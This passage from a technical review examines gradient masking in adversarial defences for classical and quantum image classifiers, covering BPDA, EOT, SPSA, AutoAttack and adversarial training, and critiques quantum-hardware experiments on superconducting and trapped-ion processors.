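- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence contains a step that nobody can differentiate or because of numerical trouble like the rounding above.
- Stochastic gradients come from defences that use randomness, so that one gradient describes only one random draw.
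- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long chains of computation, in which the product of many slopes shrinks towards zero or grows out of control.

Quantum models can have similar problems without any defence, since shot noise makes a measured gradient random and a barren plateau makes it vanish.

The study covered defences presented as secure against white-box attacks. It left out two with proofs and one presented as secure only against black-box attacks. The table gives each method's accuracy under attack, without the adversarial training used in some of the original papers.

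| Defence | What it does | Gradient problem | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compress, crop or rebuild the image | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs with unusual distances to their neighbours | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off neurons at random | Stochastic | 0% |
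| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards a more probable one | Vanishing | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar one from a generator | Vanishing | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on PGD examples | None found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Adds examples made on an earlier model | None found | 15% |

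The rows can't be read as a ranking because the datasets and budgets differ. For instance, cascade adversarial training was tested with half the budget used for ordinary adversarial training. The local intrinsic dimensionality method was proposed only as a way to characterise adversarial examples, not as a defence.

### How the attacks recovered a gradient

For shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues developed backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Suppose a defence applies JPEG compression g to an image and passes the result to a classifier f. Compression has no useful derivative, but it returns an image close to the original, so g(x) ≈ x. The attacker runs the real compression on the way forward and pretends on the way back that g did nothing:

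∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

Each gradient is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. In their creators' tests, the strongest input transformations had kept accuracy above 60%. BPDA, with averaging added for the transformations that were also random, reduced accuracy to 0% at the smallest budget the creators had considered.

Thermometer encoding needed a different stand-in. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and the code changes only when the brightness crosses a threshold. Athalye and colleagues replaced these jumps with ramps, again only in the backward pass. The original paper had reported 80% accuracy for the encoding combined with adversarial training. The new attack reduced this to 30%, below the 47% for adversarial training without the encoding. The combined model had trained on examples from a weak attack, so it had not learned to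 withstand a stronger one.

To attack random defences, Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws t:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))]

With ten random draws per step, EOT defeated stochastic activation pruning. The paper that proposed random resizing had described an attack on all the random choices as "computationally impossible", and the strongest attack tested there had left 32.8% accuracy. EOT reduced that to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if it fooled the model in all ten runs.

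PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both run a long search before classifying an image, and differentiating through that search gives useless gradients. BPDA skips the search when computing gradients, which cut PixelDefend's accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%. For Defense-GAN, Athalye and colleagues looked for adversarial examples among the images that its generator can produce. They found one every time, with changes about one and a half times as large as an undefended network required. A perfect search would have returned these images unchanged, and the classifier would have misclassified them. Defense-GAN was the only defence to survive in part, because its actual search is imperfect and altered the images enough to make the attack fail. A BPDA attack on it succeeded only 45% of the time.

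All of these attacks used gradients, and nearly all required white-box access to the defence. The exception was the attack on the local intrinsic dimensionality detector, which produced images that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence, without using the detector. The detector passed 97% of them as clean, compared with 98% of unmodified images. The ICLR cases are therefore weak evidence that gradient-free attacks in particular created a need for quantum defences. A quantum defence that hides gradients would have to withstand attackers who can approximate them as well as attackers who don't use them.

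### Substitute models and SPSA

Two years earlier, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, had shown that an attacker can get around masking using only the target's labels. Their transfer attack improves its substitute in rounds. In each round, the attacker shifts every image in the direction that most changes the substitute's output, queries the target on the shifted images, and retrains the substitute. The set of images doubles each time, so 100 handwritten digits grow to 6,400 after six rounds. FGSM examples built on such a substitute fooled a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind 78.72% of the time. Starting from 150 MNIST images raised this to 84.24%. The attack could change each pixel by 0.3 of the brightness range, which is a large budget, although people could still read the digits.

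Papernot and colleagues also attacked networks that they had adversarially trained with FGSM.

| Training budget | Attack budget | Success with the target's own gradients | Success with a substitute's gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

With the smaller training budget, an attacker who knew everything about the network did worse than one who knew only its labels. Training had made the network's gradients misleading near the data but had not removed the adversarial examples there. With the larger training budget, both attacks failed at 0.3, and the attack using the target's own gradients worked better at 0.4. Defensive distillation did not hinder the attacker who used a substitute at any of the three settings tested.

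*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) generalises from such results that a transfer attack can evade any defence that masks gradients without correcting the wrong predictions. This claim is too strong if it means that any substitute model will work. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) tested a denoising network that had won a competition against more than 100 black-box attacks. Its accuracy was 75% on examples transferred from the undefended classifier, but 0% when PGD was applied to the denoiser and classifier together. The transfer attack failed because its substitute lacked the denoiser, and its failure did not show whether the defended model had adversarial examples.

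Uesato and colleagues supply the gradient-free evidence that the ICLR study lacks. SPSA cut accuracy from 15% to 0% for a JPEG defence and from 75% to 10% for PixelDefend. The PixelDefend result is close to the 9% that Athalye and colleagues reached with BPDA at nearly the same budget, although the two teams used different versions of the defence. Even Uesato and colleagues used a gradient-free attack to break only two of the four defences they broke. They broke the other two, random resizing and the denoiser, with ordinary or averaged gradients.

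They also ran SPSA on an adversarially trained network, which kept 51% accuracy against SPSA and 47% against PGD. SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of the images. This is a useful check on PGD, though it does not prove that PGD finds every adversarial example.

SPSA needs far more computation than a gradient attack, and Uesato and colleagues suspect that a longer search would have found more adversarial examples for PixelDefend. Athalye and colleagues argue that extra computation should not count in a defence's favour, since a model is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. An exponential increase in computation would be a stronger defence, but it would have to apply to every method of attack, and in the logistic example a gradient of zero adds no queries to the binary search.

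### Warning signs of masking

A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, including ignoring the gradient. If a gradient-free or transfer attack succeeds more often than a gradient attack, the gradient attack must be missing adversarial examples, and masking is a likely reason. Athalye and colleagues list this sign together with four others:

- A one-step attack such as FGSM beats an iterative one such as PGD.
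- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not raise the attack's success rate.
- An attack with no limit on its budget succeeds less than 100% of the time, although it could replace the image entirely.

They warn that the list may not catch every case. A gradient attack can also do worse than a gradient-free one because of a badly chosen step size, and a gradient-free attack can do worse because it had too few queries. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) criticises most existing tests for giving only a yes or no, and proposes measures of how severe the masking is.

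### Why AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that researchers could test a defence without tuning the attacks. It runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes. The third, FAB, uses gradients to search for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth is the Square Attack, with 5,000 queries per image.

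One of the PGD versions uses the cross-entropy loss, which fails when the raw scores are very large. The other uses a loss designed to avoid this:

loss = −(z_y − largest other score) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the raw score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves the ratio unchanged. But the formula needs at least three classes, and the variant in AutoAttack needs four, so neither works on two-class models such as the quantum detectors for power grids.

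The Square Attack is included because it can succeed where gradients are misleading. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) states that masking does not affect the attack, which is reasonable if the attacker sees raw scores but too strong if the service returns rounded probabilities. Against one CIFAR-10 defence in Croce and Hein's tests, FAB left accuracy unchanged at 79.28%, the two PGD versions reduced it to 39.99% and 32.34%, and the Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. The defence's original paper had claimed 52.4%.

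The Square Attack is not a sufficient test by itself. Another defence kept 71.43% accuracy against it but only 0.26% against the full set of attacks. The Square Attack also did poorly against a randomised defence, leaving 78.61% accuracy, while an attack using averaged gradients left 48.81%. Croce and Hein limited the Square Attack to 1,000 iterations in that test because each comparison took 20 runs of the model, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the randomness itself.

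Under AutoAttack, 48 of 49 models without random components had lower accuracy than their original papers reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. AutoAttack has since become a standard test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the public leaderboard RobustBench had used it to compare more than 120 models.

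### Masked gradients in recent evaluations

Researchers continue to find gradient masking in new defences. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found it in a method that combines a network's internal layers at several noisy image resolutions. Adaptive attacks lowered the method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%. An earlier version of the evaluation gave incorrect results because a bug made the attack's changes to the images ten times too large.

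More recent evaluations found masking too. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports it in networks that classify marks on ballots and were not designed to hide gradients. After training, the networks were often so confident that their probabilities rounded to exactly 1 and 0, as in the logistic example. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested a defence that compresses images with a neural network. Replacing its gradient with random noise made little difference to the attack, so the real gradient had been giving the attacker almost no information. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) studies networks that communicate in all-or-nothing pulses, which have no useful derivative. It describes a form of masking that comes from training each part of the network locally, and places this form outside the three kinds from 2018.

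The tools from 2018 also have limits. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why BPDA works much less well on defences that clean images with a diffusion model, which adds noise to an image and then removes it. JPEG compression returns nearly the same image, but diffusion substantially changes even unattacked images, so an attacker who treats it as having no effect gets the wrong gradient. The attacker can instead differentiate through the whole process, but *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, cites work showing that common implementations do this incorrectly. According to the review, researchers are still developing solutions to gradient masking.

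Researchers who propose new defences now often check for masking themselves. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses the 2018 guidelines and reports no sign of it. *DRIFT* (2025) compares its gradients with slopes measured from small changes to the input and finds that they nearly match. A match alone would not be enough, because in the steep logistic example the gradient and the measured slope would both be zero. *DRIFT* therefore also reports the length of the gradient, which has a median of 1.67. A gradient that is correct close to the image but leads away from the nearest adversarial example would still pass both checks.

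*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) shows how such checks can give conflicting results. Its defence keeps 81.81% accuracy against the Square Attack and 76.63% against AutoAttack's version for random models, and the paper presents the lower accuracy against AutoAttack as evidence that the gradients are informative. But it also reports that accuracy was lower against ℓ∞ examples transferred from another network than against AutoAttack. The 2018 list treats it as a warning sign when a transfer attack is more effective than a white-box attack.

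## What adversarial training covers: an MNIST classifier and a superconducting processor

Adversarial training uses a gradient attack to produce its training examples, but it usually protects against gradient-free attacks too. Training with a strong attack moves the decision boundary away from the data, so the model tends to withstand both kinds of attack within the training budget. Outside that budget the protection can disappear, and a gradient attack may fail to reveal the loss.

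### The min-max problem

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats adversarial training as the min-max problem given earlier, in which training minimises the average worst-case loss. The worst case is taken over S, the set of all changes the attacker may make, regardless of how the attacker searches for them. For the paper's MNIST model, S contains every change of at most 0.3 to each pixel. If training could bring the worst-case loss close to zero, almost no attack within S would succeed, with or without gradients. The formula does not include changes outside S.

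Danskin's theorem justifies adjusting θ to lower the loss on PGD examples. If δ is the worst change in S, the gradient with respect to θ of the loss at x + δ gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum. Neural networks satisfy neither condition, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

To check whether PGD was missing much worse changes, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but the losses were nearly the same. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. The conjecture is a reasonable reading of the experiment, but it doesn't cover attacks that use other means.

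Moving the boundary also takes a larger network. In two dimensions, the perturbations allowed by an ℓ∞ budget fill a square around each data point, and the boundary has to pass between the squares instead of just between the points. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, they gave every image the same label.

### Inside the training budget

With ordinary training, the MNIST network correctly classified 99.2% of clean images but 6.4% of images perturbed with FGSM. With adversarial training, it scored 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% against the strongest attack tested, which ran 100 steps of PGD from 20 random starts. It scored 95.4% to 97.0% on adversarial examples transferred from other adversarially trained networks or networks with a different architecture.

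Transfer attacks are a weak test, as Uesato and colleagues showed when they broke the denoising network. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) went further and attacked the published network with gradients estimated from its scores. Within the budget of 0.3, the network kept 89% to 90% accuracy under these attacks, and 90% to 93% when the same attacks used true gradients. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained their own version and tested it with several attacks, including HopSkipJump, then called Boundary Attack++. Their network kept 91.4% accuracy. Together with the SPSA result from Uesato and colleagues, these results are good evidence that the protection within the budget does not come from masking.

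How much adversarial training protects a classifier depends on the data. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under PGD. The same architecture scored 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training. Later adversarially trained networks have improved on these 2017 results.

### The same network in the ℓ₂ norm

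Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD in the ℓ₂ norm, which they had not used in training. The MNIST network stayed quite accurate even at a distance of 4.5, where the changes were large enough to confuse a person. Schott and colleagues repeated the test with a wider range of attacks. The table gives the median ℓ₂ distance each attack needed and the adversarially trained network's accuracy when changes were limited to 1.5.

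| Attack | Information used | Undefended network, distance | Adversarially trained, distance | Adversarially trained, accuracy at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | Gradients | 1.2 | 9.0 | 91% |
| PGD | Gradients | 1.1 | 4.8 | 88% |
| PGD with estimated gradients | Scores | 1.1 | 3.4 | 88% |
| Transfer attacks | Gradients of a substitute | 1.1 | 3.7 | 94% |
| Pointwise Attack | Labels | 3.4 | 1.9 | 71% |
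| Boundary Attack | Labels | 1.2 | 1.4 | 37% |

DeepFool overestimated the distance to the nearest adversarial example by a factor of at least six. Measured with the Boundary Attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original, adversarial training increased the median distance only from 1.2 to 1.4. An attacker with scores but no gradients would also have missed these closer adversarial examples, so working without gradients does not by itself explain the Boundary Attack's success.

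Tramèr and Boneh found the cause in the network's first layer. During training, the network had learned filters of the form

z = max(0, α(x − 0.3))

where x is a pixel's brightness and α is a positive constant. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, with x = 0. An attacker who can raise each pixel by at most 0.3 cannot activate these filters, so the protection in the ℓ∞ norm is real. In the ℓ₂ norm, the attacker can spend the whole budget on a few pixels. Raising five black pixels to 0.6 takes a distance of √(5 × 0.6²) ≈ 1.34 and activates all five filters. But each filter has a slope of zero until its pixel passes 0.3, so PGD starting at the original image gets no indication that those pixels matter. The misclassified images from which the Boundary Attack starts already have many pixels above the threshold.

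The two budgets also allow very different changes. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an ℓ₂ length of 0.3 × 28 = 8.4, well above 1.4, but no single pixel could change by more than 0.3 in training. Training therefore covered many large changes spread across the image and missed small ones concentrated in a few pixels.

The adversarially trained network did worse than the undefended one against attacks that change only a few pixels but can change them by any amount. Schott and colleagues designed the Pointwise Attack for this case. It adds black and white specks until the label is wrong, then restores pixels one by one while the label stays wrong. The median adversarial example changed four pixels for the adversarially trained network and nine for the undefended one. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L₁-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) had already dropped the 0.3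 limit on the change to each pixel and found that examples with little visible distortion transferred to the adversarially trained network.

Slightly larger changes of the kind used in training also fool the network. Half of the test images have an adversarial example within 0.34 in the ℓ∞ norm, just beyond the training budget of 0.3. Schott and colleagues found the same median distance for a network that had no adversarial training but rounded every pixel to black or white. At 0.3, the adversarially trained network was 88% accurate and the other was 64% accurate, so comparing two defences at a single budget can exaggerate the difference between them.

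### Training against several kinds of change

Tramèr and Boneh prove that adding more kinds of change to S cannot always remedy this. In their constructed data, each input has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, that usually matches the class. It also has many weak features, each leaning towards the class by a small average amount η. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η can reverse the lean of every weak feature. An attacker with a budget of 2 in the ℓ₁ norm, which adds up the changes to all features, can flip the strong one.

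Inputs of class A after the ℓ∞ attack have exactly the same distribution as inputs of class B after the ℓ₁ attack. In both groups the strong feature usually points to A and the weak features lean towards B. A classifier that gets more of one group right therefore gets more of the other wrong, and its error averaged over the two attacks is at least 50%, no better than guessing. Tramèr and Boneh found a milder trade-off in real networks, though they do not claim that photographs have this structure. A CIFAR-10 network trained on both ℓ∞ and ℓ₁ changes kept 61.1% accuracy when the attacker could choose either. Without a trade-off it could have reached 66.2%, the lower score of two networks each trained on one kind of change.

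Masking made the results worse on MNIST, which shows that training on strong gradient attacks does not rule it out. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on gradient attacks in the ℓ∞, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ norms together. It resisted the ℓ∞ attacks and appeared to resist the other two, but its accuracy was only 52% under gradient-free attacks. The network had again used threshold filters, which left the ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ training attacks without a useful gradient. Masking can give a lower training loss than real robustness. The network trained only in the ℓ∞ norm had a lower loss on gradient-based ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ examples than the networks trained on those examples, but only the networks trained on them withstood stronger attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports the same weakness to the Pointwise and Boundary Attacks in MNIST networks trained on several norms.

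Rotations and shifts do not fit any of these norms. Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ∞-trained MNIST network fell from 91.4% to 0.2% accuracy when the attacker could also rotate a digit by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels. Training on rotations and shifts as well as pixel changes raised accuracy to 83.8%, but it dropped to 62.6% when the attacker combined smaller versions of both in the same image.

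### Why one-step training fails

Training on FGSM examples is much cheaper than training on PGD examples, but it can teach a network to mislead FGSM. Suppose that changing one feature by δ gives the correct class a score of

s(δ) = 0.5 + δ − 40δ³

and that a negative score means a wrong label. The slope at δ = 0 is +1, so FGSM with a budget of 0.3 lowers the feature to δ = −0.3. The score there is 1.28, higher than at the start, so the training loss is low and the network hardly changes. At δ = +0.3 the score is −0.28, and the label is wrong. PGD from δ = 0 also moves the wrong way and gets stuck near −0.09. From a random start it succeeds about 35% of the time, so 20 restarts are almost certain to find the error. An attacker who sees only labels can find it with one query at +0.3.

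Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget were not robust to PGD and did poorly on clean images. The networks had fitted the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces, a problem known as label leaking. With a small budget, the loss is often nearly linear, so FGSM and PGD find similar examples and one-step training can work. In catastrophic overfitting, a sudden version of this failure, accuracy against PGD collapses during training while accuracy against FGSM stays high.

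This explains why a substitute's gradients fooled the FGSM-trained networks of Papernot and colleagues more often than the networks' own gradients did when the training budget was small. It also makes FGSM a poor test. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy against FGSM with a budget of 0.7, although a budget of 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey.

### The cost of stronger training

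On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues ran 40 PGD steps for every training example. Each step takes a forward and a backward pass, as does the final update, so training takes about 41 times as many passes as usual. The seven steps they used on CIFAR-10 reduce this to about eight times, not counting the extra computation for the larger network. The MNIST figure is above the range of 3 to 30 times that Razavi-Far and colleagues cite, mainly because of the number of steps. Training against several kinds of perturbation multiplies the computation again, roughly in proportion to the number of kinds. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on gradient-free attacks to avoid gradient masking, but they expect this to require a lot of computation.

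### Adversarial training on ten superconducting qubits

Lu, Duan and Deng proposed adversarial training for quantum classifiers in 2020. Ren, Li and colleagues tried it on real hardware in *Experimental quantum adversarial learning with programmable superconducting qubits* (2022), using ten qubits of a 36-qubit processor. Their classifier distinguished MRI scans of hands from scans of breasts, with 500 scans for training and 100 for testing, each compressed to 16 × 16 pixels.

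The pixels are spread over the whole circuit because amplitude encoding would have required a long circuit to prepare the input state. The circuit has 260 rotation angles, each the weighted sum of a trainable parameter and a pixel value, except for four angles that have no pixel. The sign of one qubit's expectation value gives the class. After 20 rounds of training, accuracy was 92% on the training scans and 97% on the test scans.

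In a white-box attack, Ren and colleagues simulated the trained circuit on an ordinary computer, calculated the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, and changed the scans to raise the loss. They then ran the altered scans on the processor, which misclassified all the adversarial test scans shown. The attack succeeded at this level of processor noise without needing to account for it.

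To defend the classifier, the researchers made one adversarial version of every training scan, reset the trainable parameters to random values, and trained on batches that were half clean and half adversarial. After about 25 rounds, accuracy approached 100% on both clean and adversarial test scans. For one adversarial scan of a hand, the output rose from −0.26, classified as "breast", to +0.18, correctly classified as "hand".

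This is a large improvement on those scans, but it is weaker evidence of robustness than the MNIST results. Ren and colleagues computed all the adversarial scans once, against the original classifier, whereas the min-max formula requires the worst change for the current parameters. The retrained classifier started from new random parameters, and its test was in effect a transfer attack from the original one. They report no new attack on the retrained classifier, so their statement that it "becomes immune to adversarial perturbations" is too strong. Elsewhere in the paper they limit the claim to certain attacks.

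Mądry and colleagues had raised a similar objection to a classical method that trains a network on adversarial examples made with other networks. The method can help against transfer attacks, but PGD on the defended network still succeeds. Label leaking is another possible explanation. With only two classes and one attack on one model, the added pattern may reveal the correct class, because it always pushes towards the other one. Ren and colleagues also tried an attack that changed only the part of the image showing the object, but it used gradients from the same original model.

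The size of the protected region is also unclear. The published attack limits the change through the number and size of its steps and does not project the result back into a stated budget. The changes are barely visible in the printed scans, but they cannot be compared directly with a budget of 0.3 or 8/255.

Ren and colleagues also attacked quantum data, using ten-qubit states from two phases of a physical system. They inserted three small rotations on each qubit while preparing the state, which gave the attacker 30 angles to adjust, and measured the gradients on the processor. Because the attacker only adds gates, the result is always a valid quantum state, which the survey's quantum boundary attack does not guarantee. Of the 20 altered states shown, the classifier mislabelled all ten from one phase and five from the other. The adversarial training experiments covered only the classical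 images, including handwritten zeros and ones.

Making fresh adversarial examples throughout training would take many measurements on this hardware. In one round, the program updates ten groups of 26 parameters and uses 20 scans for each group. The parameter-shift rule requires two expectation values per parameter and scan, or 10 × 26 × 20 × 2 = 10,400. A PGD step on one scan requires 2 × 256 = 512 expectation values. If half the scans were adversarial and each took seven steps, the attacks would add about 358,000 expectation values per round, 34 times as many as the training itself. A simulator avoids these extra measurements for ten qubits, but not for circuits too large to simulate.

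No published work appears to test an adversarially trained quantum classifier against a gradient-free attack. *On the Generalization of Adversarially Trained Quantum Classifiers* (2025), for example, proposes a version of FGSM that changes the quantum state directly, but this is also a gradient attack. The MNIST result may not carry over to Ren and colleagues' circuit, where each pixel sets the angle of one gate, so the output varies with that pixel as a sine wave plus a constant. It cannot stay flat up to 0.3 and then start to rise, as the MNIST network's filters do. The retrained classifier could still have adversarial examples that the transferred scans missed. A label-only test would be feasible, since HopSkipJump with 1,000 queries on each of ten scans would take 10,000 expectation values, slightly fewer than one round of training.

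## A genetic algorithm against a trapped-ion quantum classifier

Adversarial training changes a classifier's training data, but a defender can also change its design. In *Realizing Quantum Adversarial Defense on a Trapped-ion Quantum Processor*, Jin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) used a genetic algorithm to attack two quantum classifiers of handwritten digits and found one much harder to fool than the other. They ran part of the comparison on a single trapped barium ion.

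### Loading the data more than once

Both classifiers use data re-uploading, a technique that Pérez-Salinas, Cervera-Lierta and colleagues (2019), in *Data re-uploading for a universal quantum classifier*, introduced. A qubit that receives its data once, in a single rotation, can only separate very simple patterns. In data re-uploading, the circuit rotates the qubit several times about different axes, and each angle is a new weighted sum of the same features plus a constant. For three rotations, by a about the y-axis, b about the z-axis and c about the y-axis again, the expectation value is

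E = cos a · cos c − sin a · cos b · sin c

More rotations add more terms and allow more complicated decision boundaries. Pérez-Salinas and colleagues compare the repeated uploads to the hidden layer of a neural network, in which every neuron receives the same input. They argue that one qubit with enough uploads could in principle reproduce any continuous function. They wanted to find how few quantum resources classification needs, and they claim no advantage over classical computers.

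The first of Jin and colleagues' two classifiers starts with principal component analysis (PCA), run on an ordinary computer. PCA finds the directions in which the training images vary most and describes each image by its position along them. To distinguish the digits 0 and 1, the researchers kept two directions, so the qubit receives two numbers instead of 784 pixel values. For 0, 1 and 2, they used kernel PCA, a non-linear version.

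The second classifier works directly on the pixels and imitates a classical convolutional network, which applies one small set of weights, called a filter, across the whole image. In the paper's example design, each qubit in a 7 × 7 grid receives a patch of 3 × 3 pixels, and all 49 qubits use the same weights. Measuring them gives 49 numbers, which a second grid of 3 × 3 qubits processes in the same way. Two of those nine qubits supply the scores for 0 and 1. No gate connects any two of the 58 qubits, so a single ion can serve as each of them in turn.

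### How the attack works

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, in this case images, combines the best ones and adds random changes. The attack is score-based, meaning that the attacker sees only the classifier's output probabilities. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the PCA step or the circuit.

The attack starts with 200 images of random pixels and rates each by its fitness:

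F = w₀ · p_adv − w₁ · RMSE(x, x_adv)

Here p_adv is the probability the classifier assigns to the wrong class, and RMSE is the root-mean-square difference between the candidate's pixels and the original's. Raising w₀ relative to w₁ favours fooling the classifier over resembling the original.

In each round, the algorithm keeps the fittest candidates, pairs them at random and creates two new images from each pair by swapping each pixel with probability one half. It then mutates some of the images by adding random noise to 10% of their pixels, but leaves the fittest image unchanged. The search ends after 500 rounds, or earlier if the ten best candidates stop changing, and returns the fittest image.

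Jin and colleagues report neither the number of queries nor the number of shots. If the algorithm evaluates 200 images in each of 500 rounds, it makes up to 100,000 queries per original image. Assuming 100 shots per qubit and one millisecond per shot, attacking 100 images could occupy the ion for almost two years. The search therefore very probably ran in simulation, with only the finished images sent to the ion.

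Other genetic attacks need far fewer queries. *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used a population of six and started from the original image with a little noise added, instead of from random pixels. Against a classical MNIST network, it forced a chosen wrong label on all 1,000 test images without changing any pixel by more than 0.3. It needed a median of 996 queries, compared with about 2.1 million for ZOO.

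### What the ion measured and what a simulator supplied

According to the footnotes in the paper's results table, most values in the rows labelled "quantum computer" come from a simulation with noise that matches the device. Only two, both for the convolutional model on two digits, come from the trapped-ion device itself.

| Model and digits | Clean, no noise | Clean, with device noise | Attacked, no noise | Attacked, with device noise |
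|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, 0 and 1 | 99.61% | 99.52% (simulated) | 45.14% | 45.24% (simulated) |
| PCA, 0 to 2 | 93.32% | 64.05% (simulated) | 48.00% | 44.00% (simulated) |
| Convolutional, 0 and 1 | 98.28% | 92.00% (ion trap) | 90.00% | 88.00% (ion trap) |
| Convolutional, 0 to 2 | 94.10% | 93.49% (simulated) | 82.00% | 78.10% (simulated) |
| Convolutional, 0 to 3 | 91.64% | 85.81% (simulated) | not reported | not reported |

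On two digits without noise, the attack lowered the PCA model's accuracy by 54 percentage points and the convolutional model's by 8, a difference too large to be sampling error. The three-digit results are less clear. Without noise, the attack lowered the PCA model's accuracy by 45 points and the convolutional model's by 12, but with simulated device noise the drops were 20 and 15 points. Noise had already reduced the PCA model's clean accuracy so much that the attack had less room to lower it further.

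Jin and colleagues describe the convolutional model's loss of accuracy on two digits as merely 4%, the drop from 92% to 88% on the ion. Each accuracy comes from 100 images, so the statistical error on the difference is about 4 points if the two sets of images are independent. The ion-trap data alone therefore can't distinguish a small effect from none. The noise-free drop of 8 points is a better estimate of the damage, because hardware noise had already lowered the ion's accuracy before the attack.

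### A weak attack

Jin and colleagues say the PCA model did no better under attack than random guessing. That is roughly true for two digits, but its 48% accuracy on three digits is well above the 33% expected from guessing. Guessing is also the wrong standard for an attack, since a successful attack makes nearly every answer wrong. The genetic algorithm failed on almost half the images even against the undefended model. GenAttack's complete success on MNIST suggests that a better search might lower the convolutional model's 90% accuracy.

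One weakness of the fitness function is that it can rank a candidate that doesn't fool the model above one that does. Suppose that w₀ and w₁ are both 1 and pixels run from 0 to 1. A candidate with p_adv = 0.55 and an RMSE of 0.20 fools a two-class model and has a fitness of 0.35. Another with p_adv = 0.45 and an RMSE of 0.05 does not fool the model but has a fitness of 0.40. The algorithm can therefore find an adversarial example and then discard it, which may have happened for some of the images counted as correctly classified.

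The mutation step may also be too small. The starting images use brightness values from 0 to 255, and the added noise has a standard deviation of 1. If both are on the same scale, a mutation typically changes a pixel by about 0.4% of the range, so the attack has to rely mainly on recombining its random starting images. Jin and colleagues warn that a genetic algorithm can settle too early on a poor solution and that separate runs can end very differently, but they report no comparison between runs.

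The attack has no fixed perturbation budget. With both weights at 1, the average pixel changed by 12.6%, which gives an ℓ₂ distance of at least 28 × 0.126 ≈ 3.5. The Boundary Attack fooled the undefended MNIST network of Schott and colleagues at a median distance of 1.2. That network had to distinguish ten digits, and a 0 differs from a 1 more than most pairs of digits do, so some of the gap is expected. The genetic-algorithm paper gives no separate averages for its two models, so it's unclear whether the attack changed the images equally in both cases. It's also unclear which setting produced the accuracies in the table, because the methods section lists only 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5 for w₁, not 1.

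### The gradients were available

Jin and colleagues chose a genetic algorithm because they considered the pipeline non-differentiable, which would rule out FGSM even for an attacker who knows the whole model. This is wrong for the models they describe, which are differentiable up to the final choice of the largest score. Linear PCA multiplies the pixels by a fixed matrix, an operation with an exact derivative. The rotations give sines and cosines, as in the three-rotation formula above, and the convolutional model passes the results through another layer of the same kind. The final choice has no useful derivative, but gradient attacks on ordinary networks avoid that step by using the scores.

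Other researchers have computed such gradients. Wendlinger, Tscharke and Debus (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Adversarial Robustness for Quantum and Classical Machine Learning*, ran PGD on simulated eight-qubit re-uploading circuits and found that small changes to the image sharply reduced accuracy. Brügmann, Herr and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Multi-Stage Kill-Chain Attack on Quantum Neural Networks*, used simulated gradients against a re-uploading classifier that took PCA features as input, in preparation for an attack on trapped-ion hardware. Such gradients can be computed on a quantum processor itself, but this is resource-intensive, as *Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor* (2025) also notes.

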